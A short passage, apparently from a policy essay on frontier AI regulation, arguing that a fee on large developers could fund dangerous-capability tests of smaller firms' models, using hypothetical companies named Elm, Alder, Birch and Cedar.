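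Exempting small firms answers the objection about costs but again leaves a fringe of firms outside the rules. Lawmakers could avoid some of this conflict by separating the duty to have a model tested from the duty to pay for the test. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws. A similar charge could fund tests of smaller developers' models for the most dangerous abilities. Elm would then have to show what its model could do, while Alder, Birch and Cedar paid most of the cost.
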